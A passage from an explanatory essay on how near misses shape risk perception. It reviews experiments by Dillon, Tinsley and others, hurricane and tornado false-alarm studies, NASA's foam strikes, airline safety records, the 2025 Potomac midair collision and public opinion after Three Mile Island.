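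After a near miss, the share of students who moved house rose by 14 percentage points in the village with rare, large disasters and by 8 points in the village with frequent, small ones. When the disaster hit their own house, it rose by 53 and 45 points respectively. Disasters in a village where the student was not living had no detectable effect. Students therefore became slightly more wary after a near miss, though far less than after a loss. The figures include moves to another house in the same village, where the risk was exactly the same.

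The results of Liang and colleagues do not outright contradict those of Dillon and Tinsley, because Liang's students saw ruined houses next to their own, while Dillon and Tinsley's participants read a few sentences about an escape. Tinsley and colleagues argue that some near misses make people complacent while others move them to act. The students also made hundreds of choices with the odds in front of them, unlike someone deciding once whether to flee a hurricane.

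### The replication record

Dillon and Tinsley, with various co-authors, published at least five papers on near misses between 2008 and 2015. One team's experiments tend to share the same materials and habits, so tests by other researchers matter more than further papers from the same team. Kirshner has provided some outside support, as have Bogani and colleagues. Heinrich and colleagues also cite a study by Rosoff, Cui and John, who described cyber-attacks to participants and reported a similar reaction to near misses.

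Studies by other researchers give more support for a reassuring effect on what people think than on what they do. Bogani and colleagues found lower perceived risk, and Kirshner's results are consistent with people judging a lucky manager leniently. The original evidence on insurance and evacuation, however, comes from imagined decisions, and Bogani and colleagues did not clearly find weaker intentions to take precautions. The two experiments with money at stake found either no change or slightly more caution.

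There seems to be no large preregistered replication of the game, insurance or evacuation experiments. Preregistration means that researchers publish their predictions and planned analysis before they collect data, so they can't choose the most favorable comparison afterwards. One of the seven datasets that Liang and colleagues pooled came from a registered replication, but that study tested how people respond to different kinds of feedback.

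Based on the Milan results, a proper test would need roughly 110 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a similar fall in perceived risk. It would need roughly 300 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a similar difference in insurance intentions, which was not statistically significant in Milan. The most useful test would repeat the evacuation experiment with odds that clearly apply to the participant's own house, and would penalize wrong decisions.

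## When does an escape make people feel less safe?

An escape is more likely to alarm people when they can see how close it came to disaster. Tinsley and colleagues tested this in 2012 by telling some participants about an earlier escape that had done no harm and others about one that had clearly almost ended badly.

Two stories of escape may differ only in a small detail. In one, a hurricane passes over a street and leaves every house undamaged. In the other, it also brings down a tree across a driveway where a car usually stands. Nobody loses anything in either case, but only the fallen tree suggests what the storm could have done.

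### One pattern in three settings

The 2012 experiments covered three decisions: whether a household should evacuate before a hurricane, what to do about a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and how to run a deep-water oil operation as a storm approached. In all three, people who saw the earlier escape as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and made riskier decisions, such as taking no precautions. Those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more likely to take precautions.

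A family that evacuates pays for the precaution and also avoids the danger, whereas on an oil rig the company loses money when work stops, while the crew and people living along the coast face much of the danger. The reaction therefore doesn't seem to depend on people picturing damage to their own homes. But all three decisions involved storms, and nobody can take credit when a storm turns away. After an escape at a factory or power station, the staff can credit themselves, which makes it easier to see the escape as a sign of resilience.

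Tinsley and her co-authors also recruited groups with different amounts of real expertise in the hazards. The pattern appeared in all of them, though it might have been weaker in the groups with more expertise.

Dillon's own summary says that people who hear how an event almost caused harm will take more precautions than people who hear only that it caused none. In the experiments, people told of the first kind, a vulnerable near miss, took precautions about as often as people told of no near miss at all. The alarming story therefore seems to leave people about as careful as they would otherwise have been, while the reassuring one makes them less careful.

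In these experiments, the alarming detail mostly cancelled the reassurance. But in some of the experiments with money at stake, described earlier, a near miss made people slightly more cautious than before. Those participants watched the near miss happen instead of reading about it.

### What the detail changes

If harmless memories make a hazard feel safer even when its stated odds don't change, that may also explain why a detail such as a fallen tree makes a difference. People who remember a quiet night picture the next storm as quiet too, unless they also remember something frightening, like the tree coming down.

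A change in the harm people imagine can reverse their decision even if the probability stays the same. Suppose a family is told that a storm has a 20 percent chance of damaging its home, and leaving would cost $600. If the family pictures $1,000 of harm, the expected loss from staying is $200, so it stays. If it pictures $10,000 of harm, including the risk of injury, the expected loss is $2,000, so it leaves. In both cases, the family could correctly tell a researcher that the chance of damage is 20 percent.

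Whether either family is making a mistake depends on what the scenario specifies. Tinsley and colleagues say that people reassured by a near miss underestimate the danger "illegitimately". That is right if the scenario fixes both the probability and the size of the harm, but then the fallen tree is as irrelevant as the quiet night, and people who become cautious because of the tree would be correcting one error with another. If the scenario leaves the size of the harm open, the tree is legitimate evidence of how strong the storms are, and it makes sense to respond to it.

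Outside the laboratory, details like this usually do carry information. Suppose that someone thinks a storm damages about one house in twenty, and holds this belief about as firmly as if they had seen one damaged house among twenty. A storm then passes over a street of ten houses. If it damages none, the estimate should fall from 5 percent to 3.3 percent. If it damages one, belonging to a neighbour, the estimate should rise to 6.7 percent. The person's own house escaped in both cases, but only one of the escapes is reassuring. (The calculation treats the houses as independent of one another, which is generous, since one strong gust can damage several.)

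The damaged house would also reassure someone who started with a different belief. A person who had no idea how destructive storms were, and who put the chance of damage to a house at one half, should lower that estimate to about 17 percent after seeing one house in ten damaged. Visible damage should alarm people who had expected less of it and reassure people who had expected more.

### Failed terrorist attacks

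Researchers can also test this idea with terrorism, a hazard that people create on purpose. Suppose a man carries a bomb onto a crowded train and it fails to explode. Officials can truthfully call this a foiled plot, because passengers spotted him and the police arrested him within minutes. They can also truthfully call it an attack that nearly succeeded, because only a loose wire saved the passengers.

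A foiled plot isn't a near miss if luck played little part in the escape, as when police have followed a would-be bomber for months and secretly disabled his bomb. The public often can't tell how much luck was involved, because the evidence is secret and the agencies would prefer to appear in control.

Dillon, Tinsley and Burns (2014), in *Near-Misses and Future Disaster Preparedness*, asked what leads people to see an event as a sign of resilience or vulnerability. They point out that organisations commonly change after visible failures, as with American security policy after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and shelter policy after Hurricane Katrina. Events that fall short of disaster have no such obvious lesson. Dillon and her colleagues measured what shaped people's interpretations and found that people who thought the system had proved resilient took more risks, while those who thought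 it had proved vulnerable were more inclined to prepare.

People don't seem to readily notice the role of luck in a near miss. CREATE, a terrorism research centre at the University of Southern California, funded work by Dillon, Tinsley and Gary Shiffman on reactions to news of attacks. According to CREATE's *Individuals’ Responses to Near-Miss Events over Time*, participants largely discounted a near miss, including that it could have killed people if not for luck. An account that simply reports a failed attack may therefore lead most readers to see the failure as a sign of resilience.

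The same project shows that alarm does not always lead to useful precautions. Participants who read only the news of an attack felt less able to cope with terrorism, and were more inclined to put off going to a public event over the following days, than participants who also read what the researchers call a risk inoculation message. The researchers believed the message made people think more analytically, and were still testing that idea. Leaving a flood zone before a hurricane can save someone's life, but staying home from a concert after an attack elsewhere usually makes very little difference to their safety.

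### How alarm fades

*Evolving Risk Perceptions About Near-Miss Terrorist Events*, a paper in the journal *Decision Analysis*, tracked reactions over time in a field study and two laboratory experiments. People react strongly to a successful attack and then gradually calm down, and the paper found the same pattern after failed attacks. As time passed, people saw another attack of the same kind as less of a risk and thought the failed attack had been less close to succeeding.

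The change in how close people thought the attack came to succeeding is harder to justify than the change in their estimate of risk. If months pass without a similar attack, it can be reasonable to lower the estimated risk of one. But the passing of time doesn't alter how close the original attack came. Unless investigators discover something new, such as that the bomb could never have worked, people must have misjudged the closeness either at first or later.

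The fading sense of closeness partly explained the fall in perceived risk. This result has the same weakness as the finding that optimism explains the near-miss effect. News coverage dwindles and memories lose detail, and either change could make an attack seem both less close and less likely to be repeated, without one belief causing the other.

Fear of terrorism in general faded more slowly than fear of the particular kind of attack, and further attempts revived it. This looks like the opposite of the hurricane studies, in which people who had heard of several escapes were less likely to insure their homes. One possible explanation comes from the model of hazards and defences set out earlier. People on a hurricane coast already know that storms come every year, so they learn mostly about their defences from another harmless storm. Few people know how many terrorists are planning attacks,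 so they learn mostly from another attempt that the hazard is more common than they had thought. Terrorists, unlike storms, can also learn from a failure and try again. None of the experiments tested this explanation.

People also relied on reference points, meaning other events they could compare with the near miss. Without them, participants found it difficult to judge either the risk or how close the attack had come. Someone who remembers a similar bomb that killed dozens of people can easily picture what a working version would have done, while someone who has only heard of crude devices that failed may put the new one in the same category. The two could read identical news reports and still disagree about the attack because they know about different earlier ones.

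This affects professionals as well as the public. The paper advises intelligence agencies to consider the biases their staff may develop from repeatedly examining failed attacks. An analyst who has read about fifty failed attacks has many more reference points than a newspaper reader, but they are all reassuring unless the files also cover successful attacks.

### People who are usually reassured

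*A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* uses item response theory to choose the ten questions in the Near-Miss Appraisal Scale, the questionnaire mentioned earlier on how people react to near misses. This statistical method estimates how likely a person with a given level of a trait is to choose each answer to a question, which shows how well the question separates people who have a lot of the trait from those who have little. "Polytomous" means that the questions have more than two possible answers, as in a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement.

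To check that the new scale measured something older scales didn't, its developers compared people's scores on it with their scores on risk taking and on locus of control, which is how far people believe that they, and not outside forces, determine what happens to them. They concluded that near-miss appraisal was distinct from both. For example, a person can dislike gambling and still habitually regard a close call as proof that things turn out fine.

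This is evidence that some people are more easily reassured than others, but it doesn't show that the tendency lasts for years. The scale asks people about hypothetical near misses, and its developers checked its predictions against the same people's responses to an imaginary disaster. A stronger test would be to give the scale to people in a hurricane zone before the season starts and record who evacuates.

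If people differ in this way, an average can hide strong reactions. A near miss that makes a third of a town more careful and another third less careful would appear to have no effect in a survey that compared average scores. The mix of people may also change over time, because people frightened by a close call have more reason to move away. Those who remain on a dangerous coast after several escapes could then be more easily reassured than the original population, even if no one had changed their mind.

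### Features that favour each reading

The experiments suggest that several features of an event influence whether people find it alarming or reassuring. They do not show which features matter most when they conflict. The last row of the table comes from the model of risk, not an experiment.

| Feature | Favours the resilient reading | Favours the vulnerable reading | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Nothing nearby suffered any damage | Something nearby suffered damage, or obviously almost did | Tinsley and colleagues; Liang and colleagues |
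| Reason for the escape | Safeguards or skill appear to have worked | Luck is hard to overlook | Dillon; CREATE |
| Comparison | People know of no similar event that ended badly | People know of a similar event that ended badly | *Evolving Risk Perceptions About Near-Miss Terrorist Events* |
| Time | The event is long past | The event is recent | *Evolving Risk Perceptions About Near-Miss Terrorist Events* |
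| Later events | Nothing similar follows | Another attempt or failure follows | *Evolving Risk Perceptions About Near-Miss Terrorist Events* |
| Familiarity | People already knew that the hazard was common | People had thought the hazard rare or impossible | The model of hazards and defences |

Tampa Bay's escape from Hurricane Ian had some features that could alarm residents and others that could reassure them. They could easily compare themselves with Fort Myers, which the storm hit, and it was clear that Ian's late turn had saved them, not their sea walls. But their own streets were mostly intact, and they had always known that hurricanes come to Florida. If the sense of danger fades after hurricanes as it does after failed attacks, residents' sense of how close Ian had come would have begun to fade within months, while they still saw their undamaged streets every day.

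## Do real residents and real organisations learn from near misses?

Researchers cannot randomly assign people to experience a hurricane near miss, so evidence about real residents is harder to interpret than the experiments. When a storm turns away, people may relax simply because the immediate danger has passed. Organisations leave better records, but investigators usually examine them closely only after a disaster.

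### Florida before and after Hurricane Dorian

At the end of August 2019, forecasters expected Hurricane Dorian to strike Florida's east coast. For *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian* (2024), de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues interviewed 871 residents of flood-prone neighbourhoods in the forecast path by telephone between 29 August and 2 September, asking how they felt about floods. Dorian devastated the northern Bahamas, then turned north and never came ashore in Florida. Several months later, the researchers questioned 255 of the same people again.

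Both times, people rated how worried they were about a flood at home and how concerned they were about its consequences, and estimated the yearly chance of a flood and the cost of repairing the damage. Average worry fell from 2.6 to 2.4. If nothing had really changed, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 1.7 percent of the time (p = 0.017). The other three measures also fell, but by too little to rule out chance. Testing four measures makes a chance finding more likely, and a common correction for this requires a p-value below 0.0125, so even the fall in worry is uncertain by that standard.

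Dillon and Tinsley's felt-risk account predicts that worry will fall while estimates of the odds stay roughly steady, as happened here. But worry would probably have fallen anyway, because a major hurricane was heading towards these people in August and not months later. During the five days of interviews, worry and concern were higher when Dorian's winds were stronger, while estimates of the yearly chance of a flood did not follow the wind speed. People's general worry about floods therefore seems to rise and fall with the storm in the news.

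Suppose a resident's worry is normally 2.4, rises to 2.6 as a hurricane approaches and returns to 2.4 once it has passed. The resident has calmed down but is no less worried than before the hurricane approached. A near-miss effect would mean that worry fell below what it would have been if Dorian had never threatened Florida. To show that, the study needed a survey from before the storm approached or a comparison group of similar people whom it did not threaten, and it had neither.

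The same difficulty affects the study's largest change. People's average stated willingness to take risks in general fell from 3.9 to 2.8. This looks different from Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, in which a harmless near miss changed people's optimism but not their appetite for risk. But de Wolf and colleagues note that greater caution during an emergency is not surprising.

The people interviewed were also older and better educated than most coastal residents. About half were 65 or over, compared with a quarter of the coastal population. Only 12 percent of those contacted took part. The before-and-after comparison covers feelings and beliefs, so it can't show whether anyone prepared less for the next storm.

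### Hurricanes Bertha and Fran

A study of two hurricanes in 1996 comes closer to testing what people do. As Bertha and then Fran approached South Carolina, the governor ordered almost identical evacuations of the coast, but both storms came ashore in North Carolina. Less than two weeks after Fran, Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed 128 people in Hilton Head and 143 in Myrtle Beach, mostly at the entrances of large shops (Dow 1998, *Crying Wolf*).

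Evacuation rose from 42 percent for Bertha to 60 percent for Fran, whereas it should have fallen if Bertha had taught people to ignore warnings. Seventy-six percent made the same choice both times. If everyone faced both storms, about 21 percent left only for Fran and about 3 percent left only for Bertha. Only that 3 percent behaved as the cry-wolf effect predicts.

Fran was the stronger storm, so the rise in evacuations doesn't prove that Bertha had no effect. Perhaps 70 percent would have left for Fran if Bertha had never come. People's stated reasons are better evidence. When Dow and Cutter asked people whether they would evacuate for another hurricane, about a third said yes, 48 percent said it depended and 21 percent said no. (Elsewhere in the same presentation, Dow puts the share who would never leave at almost a third.) Only a few of those who said no blamed the earlier misses, and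 one of them complained that "Government leaders cried wolf too often". Most of those who said no had not left for either storm, and the most common reason was that they thought their homes were safe.

That reason could still reflect a near-miss effect. A family whose house has come through several storms may trust the house too much without losing any faith in forecasters. Dow and Cutter did not ask how people came to think their homes were safe. They found that previous experience of a hurricane threat did not distinguish those who left from those who stayed, which counts against a strong near-miss effect. But "experience" there covers both storms that hit and storms that missed, and these could have pushed people in opposite directions.

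Robin Dillon has used the study as a starting point for her own research. In *How near misses influence disaster decision-making*, published under the name Dillon-Merrill, she says that people's decisions depend on how they combine information about past storms with the features of the present one. Many of the South Carolina residents seem to have done that. Those who said it depended mentioned the storm's strength, its path and the chance of flooding, and fewer than 2 percent of them mentioned orders from officials.

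When a listener asked how to get more people to evacuate, Dow said she was most concerned about those who would not leave under any circumstances. She also concluded that officials had lost credibility. In the survey, 15 to 18 percent of people named the Weather Channel as their most reliable source of information, and 6 to 8 percent named the governor's office. But a survey taken after both storms can't measure a loss of credibility directly, and cable television and the internet were giving people other sources of information during the same period.

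### Later research on false alarms

Officials often accept the risk of a needless evacuation. The Los Angeles Times' *Meandering Bertha Forces Evacuations* (1996) reported that as Bertha neared Florida, Governor Lawton Chiles said he would rather have people angry with him for making them move than see them caught by the storm. That choice is easy if the cry-wolf effect is weak, and later research on hurricanes mostly supports it. After four hurricanes struck Florida in 2004, researchers asked residents why they had ignored evacuation orders. The magazine Governing reported that the two main reasons were that people had not expected the storm to hit their area or had thought their houses would be safe if it did.

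Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different proportions of false warnings. Where the proportion was higher by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies, tornadoes killed an estimated 12 to 29 percent more people, other things being equal. This suggests that people who hear many false warnings are slower to take shelter. But areas also differ in ways that a statistical model may miss, such as housing quality and radar coverage.

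*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) found a similar pattern in surveys. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves. Yet a county's actual false alarm rate did not predict its residents' estimates of that rate. This is odd if people stop responding because they have noticed that warnings are often wrong. Either they learn from false alarms without being able to report what they have learned, or something else about those counties explains their behaviour.

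An experiment can hold such differences fixed. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants repeatedly decided whether to salt a town's roads, using advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Very high rates of false alarms led to worse decisions, but slightly lowering the rate made no significant difference. Telling participants the probability of frost helped more. A forecast of a 30 percent chance of frost isn't wrong just because the night stays mild.

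Hurricane evacuations are much rarer than tornado warnings, so most coastal residents have experienced far fewer false alarms. They can also track a hurricane for days and see why it missed, while someone sheltering from a tornado that never comes may learn only that the siren was wrong. These differences could explain why the cry-wolf effect appears with tornado warnings but not hurricane evacuations, although none of these studies tested that directly.

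### Foam strikes before Columbia

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the space shuttle Columbia about 82 seconds after launch and hit its left wing. On 1 February, as Columbia returned to Earth, hot gas entered the damaged wing and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had seen foam fall for years and had gradually stopped treating it as a danger to the crew.

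NASA's original requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris that could damage the shuttle. Yet on the first shuttle flight, in 1981, debris damaged so many of Columbia's heat-resistant tiles that engineers replaced more than 300. The Board found evidence of foam loss on 65 of the 79 flights for which usable pictures existed. After each safe landing, technicians repaired the tiles, and managers increasingly regarded the damage as a maintenance problem.

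In October 2002, foam broke off the shuttle Atlantis's tank and dented one of its booster rockets. It came from the same part of the tank as the foam that later damaged Columbia. Managers did not classify the event as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required an explanation before the next launch, and another shuttle flew the following month. When engineers later asked for pictures of Columbia's wing in orbit, managers did not pursue the request.

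The sociologist Diane Vaughan had already named this process the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the shuttle lost in 1986 after a booster seal failed. Engineers find a departure from the design, investigate it and decide that it is tolerable. Their decision becomes part of the official record, so they judge the next departure against the new standard instead of the original one. After several rounds, the organisation accepts a condition it would have rejected at the start. In Vaughan's account, the engineers were not reckless and mostly followed NASA's own rules, which made the gradual change hard for insiders to see.

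Normalisation of deviance is broader than the near-miss effect. In the experiments, people who hear of a narrow escape feel safer. At NASA, the escapes also changed documents, categories and launch procedures, so a new manager who felt no false security would still have inherited the lower standard. This makes complacency harder to correct in an organisation than in an individual.

The safe landings should have made a careful engineer somewhat less worried about foam, but they justified less confidence than they appeared to. Suppose engineers began with the weak prior from the earlier example, Beta(1, 9), which gives foam a one-in-ten chance of destroying a shuttle on any flight where it comes off. After 60 such flights without a disaster, the estimate should fall to one in 70. The chance of losing a shuttle in the next 50 such flights would still be about 42 percent. This calculation treats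 all pieces of foam alike, which favours NASA, because large pieces were more dangerous than small ones.

### Which near misses airlines learned from

Challenger and Columbia became famous because they ended badly, so they can't show how often organisations ignore near misses. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) used records from 1990 to 2007 to study US airlines in general. It compared each airline with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between airlines, such as whether one mainly flies in difficult weather.

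The results for near misses depended on how obvious the danger was. Airlines had fewer accidents after their own accidents, after other airlines' accidents and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not measurably improve after near misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger. An engine fire that the crew puts out may lead to an investigation, while a more ordinary fault that causes no harm only by luck may lead just to a repair, even if both came equally close to disaster.

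This is the best field support for the laboratory finding that a visibly dangerous near miss has a different effect from one that doesn't look dangerous. It covers a whole industry over 18 years and measures accidents rather than intentions. However, the three researchers who did the analysis had also worked on the laboratory studies, and they had to decide which near misses counted as obviously dangerous. An airline also tends to do better after an unusually bad year whether or not it has learned anything, though that can't easily explain why airlines improved after accidents at other companies.

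The other weakness is that the quiet near misses might have contained less to learn. Some may have posed so little danger that an airline had no reason to change much. The study can't fully establish whether airlines overlooked useful warnings or were right to ignore these events.

### The collision over the Potomac

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided beside Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport and fell into the Potomac River. The collision killed all 67 people on board and was the deadliest American aviation accident since November 2001, according to *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

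The helicopter was flying south along Route 4, a charted path over the river that ran close to the approach to runway 33. The jet's pilots had planned to land on runway 1 until a controller asked them to switch. The helicopter crew said they could see the jet and asked to keep clear of it by eye, known as visual separation. About 20 seconds before the collision, the controller told the crew to pass behind the jet, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone button, which blocked part of the instruction.

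Visual separation had worked at the airport many times. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, her testimony to Congress as the NTSB's chair, Homendy (2026) explains that this success made it harder for a busy controller to notice when a pilot failed to keep clear. Each success had confirmed the expectation that the next pilot would keep clear too. But most of those successes were in easier conditions, since only about 7 percent of planes landing towards the north used runway 33.

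The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) reports several measures of earlier close encounters near the airport. The first three rows below count encounters between commercial planes and helicopters by distance, and the second and third are subsets of the first.

| What investigators counted | Period | Total | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 nautical mile apart sideways and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 | 390 |
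| Less than 600 feet apart sideways and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 210 | 5.4 |
| Less than 1,500 feet apart sideways and 200 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 85 | 2.2 |
| Airline alarms telling a crew to climb or descend because of a helicopter | 2021 to 2024 | 78 | 1.6 |
| Pilots' voluntary reports of close calls with helicopters | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 | 1.5 |

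News reports gave most attention to the largest figure. FLYING's *NTSB Urges ‘Immediate Action’ at D.C. Airport Following Fatal Midair* described more than 15,000 near misses. Many of these encounters were probably not near misses, because the count includes cases in which pilots were properly keeping clear of each other by sight. A near miss requires a real chance of disaster, which radar distance alone can't establish.

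Even so, 15,214 encounters without a collision gave little assurance. On that record alone, the true risk could plausibly have been as high as one collision in about 5,000 encounters, by the usual statistical standard. At 390 encounters a month, that would mean almost one collision a year. A longer record could have narrowed the range, but nobody routinely added up the encounters.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, had a system that automatically flagged risky events. It flagged 874 around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, and the FAA's reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. The reviewers mainly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, so if aircraft passed close together under an approved procedure, they could judge the event compliant even though a pilot would have considered it a narrow escape.

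The airport's low rate of alarms telling airline crews to climb or descend gave little information about the place where helicopters passed beneath landing planes. The rate was 13.9 per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationwide, which could make the airport look safe. But the Potomac collision happened at about 278 feet, and these alarms do not sound when a descending plane is less than 900 feet above the ground, because they would produce too many false warnings there.

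### The warning that some people took

One earlier near miss did alarm people, when a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013. In response, controllers at the airport proposed that the FAA move or abolish that stretch of Route 4, and they repeated the proposal in later years. They also asked for warnings on the pilots' charts. Officials rejected the warnings because, they said, such "hotspots" were meant for aircraft on the ground. Members of the controllers' group recalled getting no explanation of why the route stayed where it was.

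The controllers handled the traffic every day and could picture what had almost happened. Managers higher up had other responsibilities, including keeping a crowded airport running, and the evidence doesn't show how they judged the danger. They may have found the near miss reassuring, or accepted that it was dangerous but thought a change would be too difficult. The experiments explain only the first possibility. According to Homendy, tower staff had also grown used to a "make it work" approach to heavy traffic, which resembles the normalisation that Vaughan described.

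A change to the tower's paperwork may have reinforced the habit. Until 2023, a supervisor who assigned one controller to handle both helicopters and planes had to write down when and why. The NTSB found that supervisors were less likely to consider the risk after the tower dropped that rule. On the night of the collision, one controller was doing both jobs, although enough staff were on duty to separate them.

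The Army's problem was different and is hard to blame on complacency, because helicopter pilots could have a near miss without knowing it. The Army's search of near-miss reports from October 2019 to February 2025 found 24, none of them near the airport. Yet radar data showed that 260 of 523 helicopter flights on the relevant stretch of Route 4 had exceeded the height limit at least once. A helicopter without its own collision alarm could set off an airliner's alarm without the helicopter's pilot finding out. One helicopter operator changed its procedures when it learned that it had been involved in such events.

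In its final verdict, on the page *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, the NTSB attributed the collision partly to the FAA's placement of the route, its failure to review the data and act on recommendations, and its reliance on pilots to keep clear by eye. It also blamed the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear, the controllers' workload and the Army's failure to make pilots aware of errors in their altimeters. The NTSB asked the FAA to define a close encounter objectively and to publish a database of them, so that an airport's record would depend less on each reviewer's judgement.

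Hindsight affects any judgement of the FAA. After a collision, every earlier encounter looks like a clear warning, but officials were receiving reports from hundreds of airports. The best answer to that objection is that the controllers had identified the dangerous stretch of river in their proposals years before anyone died there. By January 2026 the FAA had removed Route 4 from its charts.

### What experiments leave out

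The laboratory effect depends on people knowing about a near miss and interpreting it. Tinsley and her colleagues gave every participant a clear account, while the Army's pilots often received none and the FAA's information was spread across several databases. An organisation can fail to learn even if the full story would have alarmed every member. Better reporting would help there, but would do less for managers who already know about a near miss and see it as proof that the system works.

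The evidence that near misses have a lasting effect on residents is weak. The Dorian study found less worry after the storm but could not separate the effect of the near miss from that of the emergency ending, and the South Carolina survey found that most people made the same decision twice. Neither study rules out an effect of the size seen in the experiments. Researchers could test this more firmly by questioning people on a hurricane coast every spring, recording who later bought insurance or evacuated, and comparing people whom a storm had narrowly missed with similar people whom no storm had threatened.

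The organisational evidence supports the distinction between visible and quiet danger more than it supports the idea that near misses generally reassure. Airlines improved after near misses that looked dangerous, and the 2013 near collision prompted the controllers to act. But the Potomac case shows that the people who take a near miss as a warning may lack the power to change anything.

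## Why did Three Mile Island alarm the public while Y2K came to look like a false alarm?

Coastal residents and air traffic controllers know their hazards firsthand, but few people in 1979 knew what a damaged reactor could do, and few in 1999 knew how old software would handle the year 2000. The public relied on experts, companies and journalists, so each event also affected what people thought of those sources. After the accident at Three Mile Island, many Americans turned against building more nuclear plants. When Y2K passed quietly, more people came to believe the danger had been exaggerated.

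### Opinion before and after the accident

On 28 March 1979, pumps failed at one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island. The reactor shut down, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped through it. Because of misleading instruments, the operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted. The containment, a thick concrete building around the reactor, kept in nearly all the radioactive material, and nobody died at the time.

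According to Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, a review of more than 40 polls, some people were reassured by the accident because the emergency systems had worked and no one was hurt, while others believed that only luck had prevented a catastrophe. Harris pollsters had been asking Americans for years whether they favoured building more nuclear plants.

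| When Harris asked | Supporters' lead over opponents |
|---|---|
| Before the accident | 26 points |
| Shortly after it | 1 point |
| August 1979 | 19 points |
| October and November 1979 | Opponents ahead in two polls |
| January 1980 | 12 points |

The fall in supporters' lead from 26 points to 12 is equivalent to about seven people in a hundred moving from support to opposition, since the lead shrinks by two points for each one who switches. Supporters had regained most of their lead by August. They lost it again in the autumn, although there had been no second accident. The first was back in the news around the time that the Kemeny Commission, the presidential panel investigating it, published its report.

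Support for nuclear power had started to fall before Three Mile Island. Supporters once outnumbered opponents by three to one in the Harris poll, but only by two to one in October 1978. That month, Harris also found that people opposed a nuclear plant in their own community by 56 to 35 percent, a sharp reversal of earlier results. CBS News and the New York Times asked the same question shortly after the accident and got nearly the same answers. Some of the support lost by 1980 might therefore have disappeared even without the accident.

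HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen* describes a 1979 poll in which 42 percent said the Three Mile Island accident had made them less inclined to support nuclear power, but just as many said it had not affected their opinion, and only 23 percent wanted all the plants closed. The Christian Science Monitor's *What's happened since TMI* quotes a disappointed anti-nuclear campaigner a year after the accident: "It is almost as if Three Mile Island never occurred."

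Forty years after the accident, Gallup found 49 percent of Americans in favour of nuclear energy and 49 percent against. Those figures can't measure the accident's lasting effect, because the much worse disasters at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 came in between.

### Signal value and social amplification

Paul Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) uses the idea of signal value to explain why the harm an event does is a poor guide to the public's reaction. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988), a broader account that Slovic co-wrote, argues that a small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory can alarm a whole country if people conclude that those in charge do not understand the technology, cannot control it or are not competent to manage it.

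Such an accident leads people to raise their estimates of the risk at every plant of the same kind, which can be reasonable. If the accident happened because operators misunderstood their instruments, and operators elsewhere had similar training and instruments, it is evidence about those plants too.

Kasperson and his co-authors write that people may decide managers are hiding something when officials resign in protest, or that experts do not understand the hazard when scientists argue in public. After Three Mile Island, majorities consistently told pollsters that Metropolitan Edison, which ran the plant, had concealed the danger. The public was divided on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, with 44 percent rating its performance positively and 41 percent negatively.

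In social amplification, a warning grows or shrinks as people pass it on. In the first stage, scientists, agencies, journalists, campaigners and friends each select from what they have heard, add an interpretation and repeat it. Concern tends to grow when coverage is heavy, when experts disagree, and when the story is dramatic or calls up powerful images such as mushroom clouds. During the Three Mile Island accident, reports that a hydrogen bubble might blow the top off the reactor within two days increased fear near the plant and abroad. Engineers later concluded that the bubble could not have exploded because there was too little oxygen.

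In the second stage, people interpret the information and act on it, and others react to what they do. After Three Mile Island, nuclear plants worldwide shut down and restarted more often for safety checks. These are the riskiest phases of a reactor's operation, so the checks may have added to the danger they were meant to reduce. The process can also work in reverse, which Kasperson and his co-authors call attenuation. They give the examples of indoor radon and smoking, serious hazards that attract relatively little public concern.

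A weakness of the theory is that it can explain almost any public reaction after the event, attributing alarm to society amplifying the risk and calm to society attenuating it. Kasperson and his co-authors call their account a fledgling framework and leave open whether it could predict public reactions.

The polls on safety also fit the theory less well than the polls on new plants. A week after the accident, 30 percent of Americans told Harris pollsters that nuclear plants were "not so safe", only two points more than in October 1978. The share who called them very or somewhat safe rose from 64 to 67 percent, although fewer chose "very safe". If people had decided that reactors in general were much more dangerous than they had thought, these figures should have changed more.

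Other poll answers showed more alarm. In three early national polls, between 50 and 75 percent of respondents rejected the idea that the accident was a freak occurrence. In a Washington, D.C., poll, about half thought a much worse accident was at least somewhat likely. These polls can't show that the accident created those beliefs. Many people may already have thought of nuclear power as a risk worth taking, and the accident made some of them less willing to accept more of that risk.

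### The repairs and the quiet night

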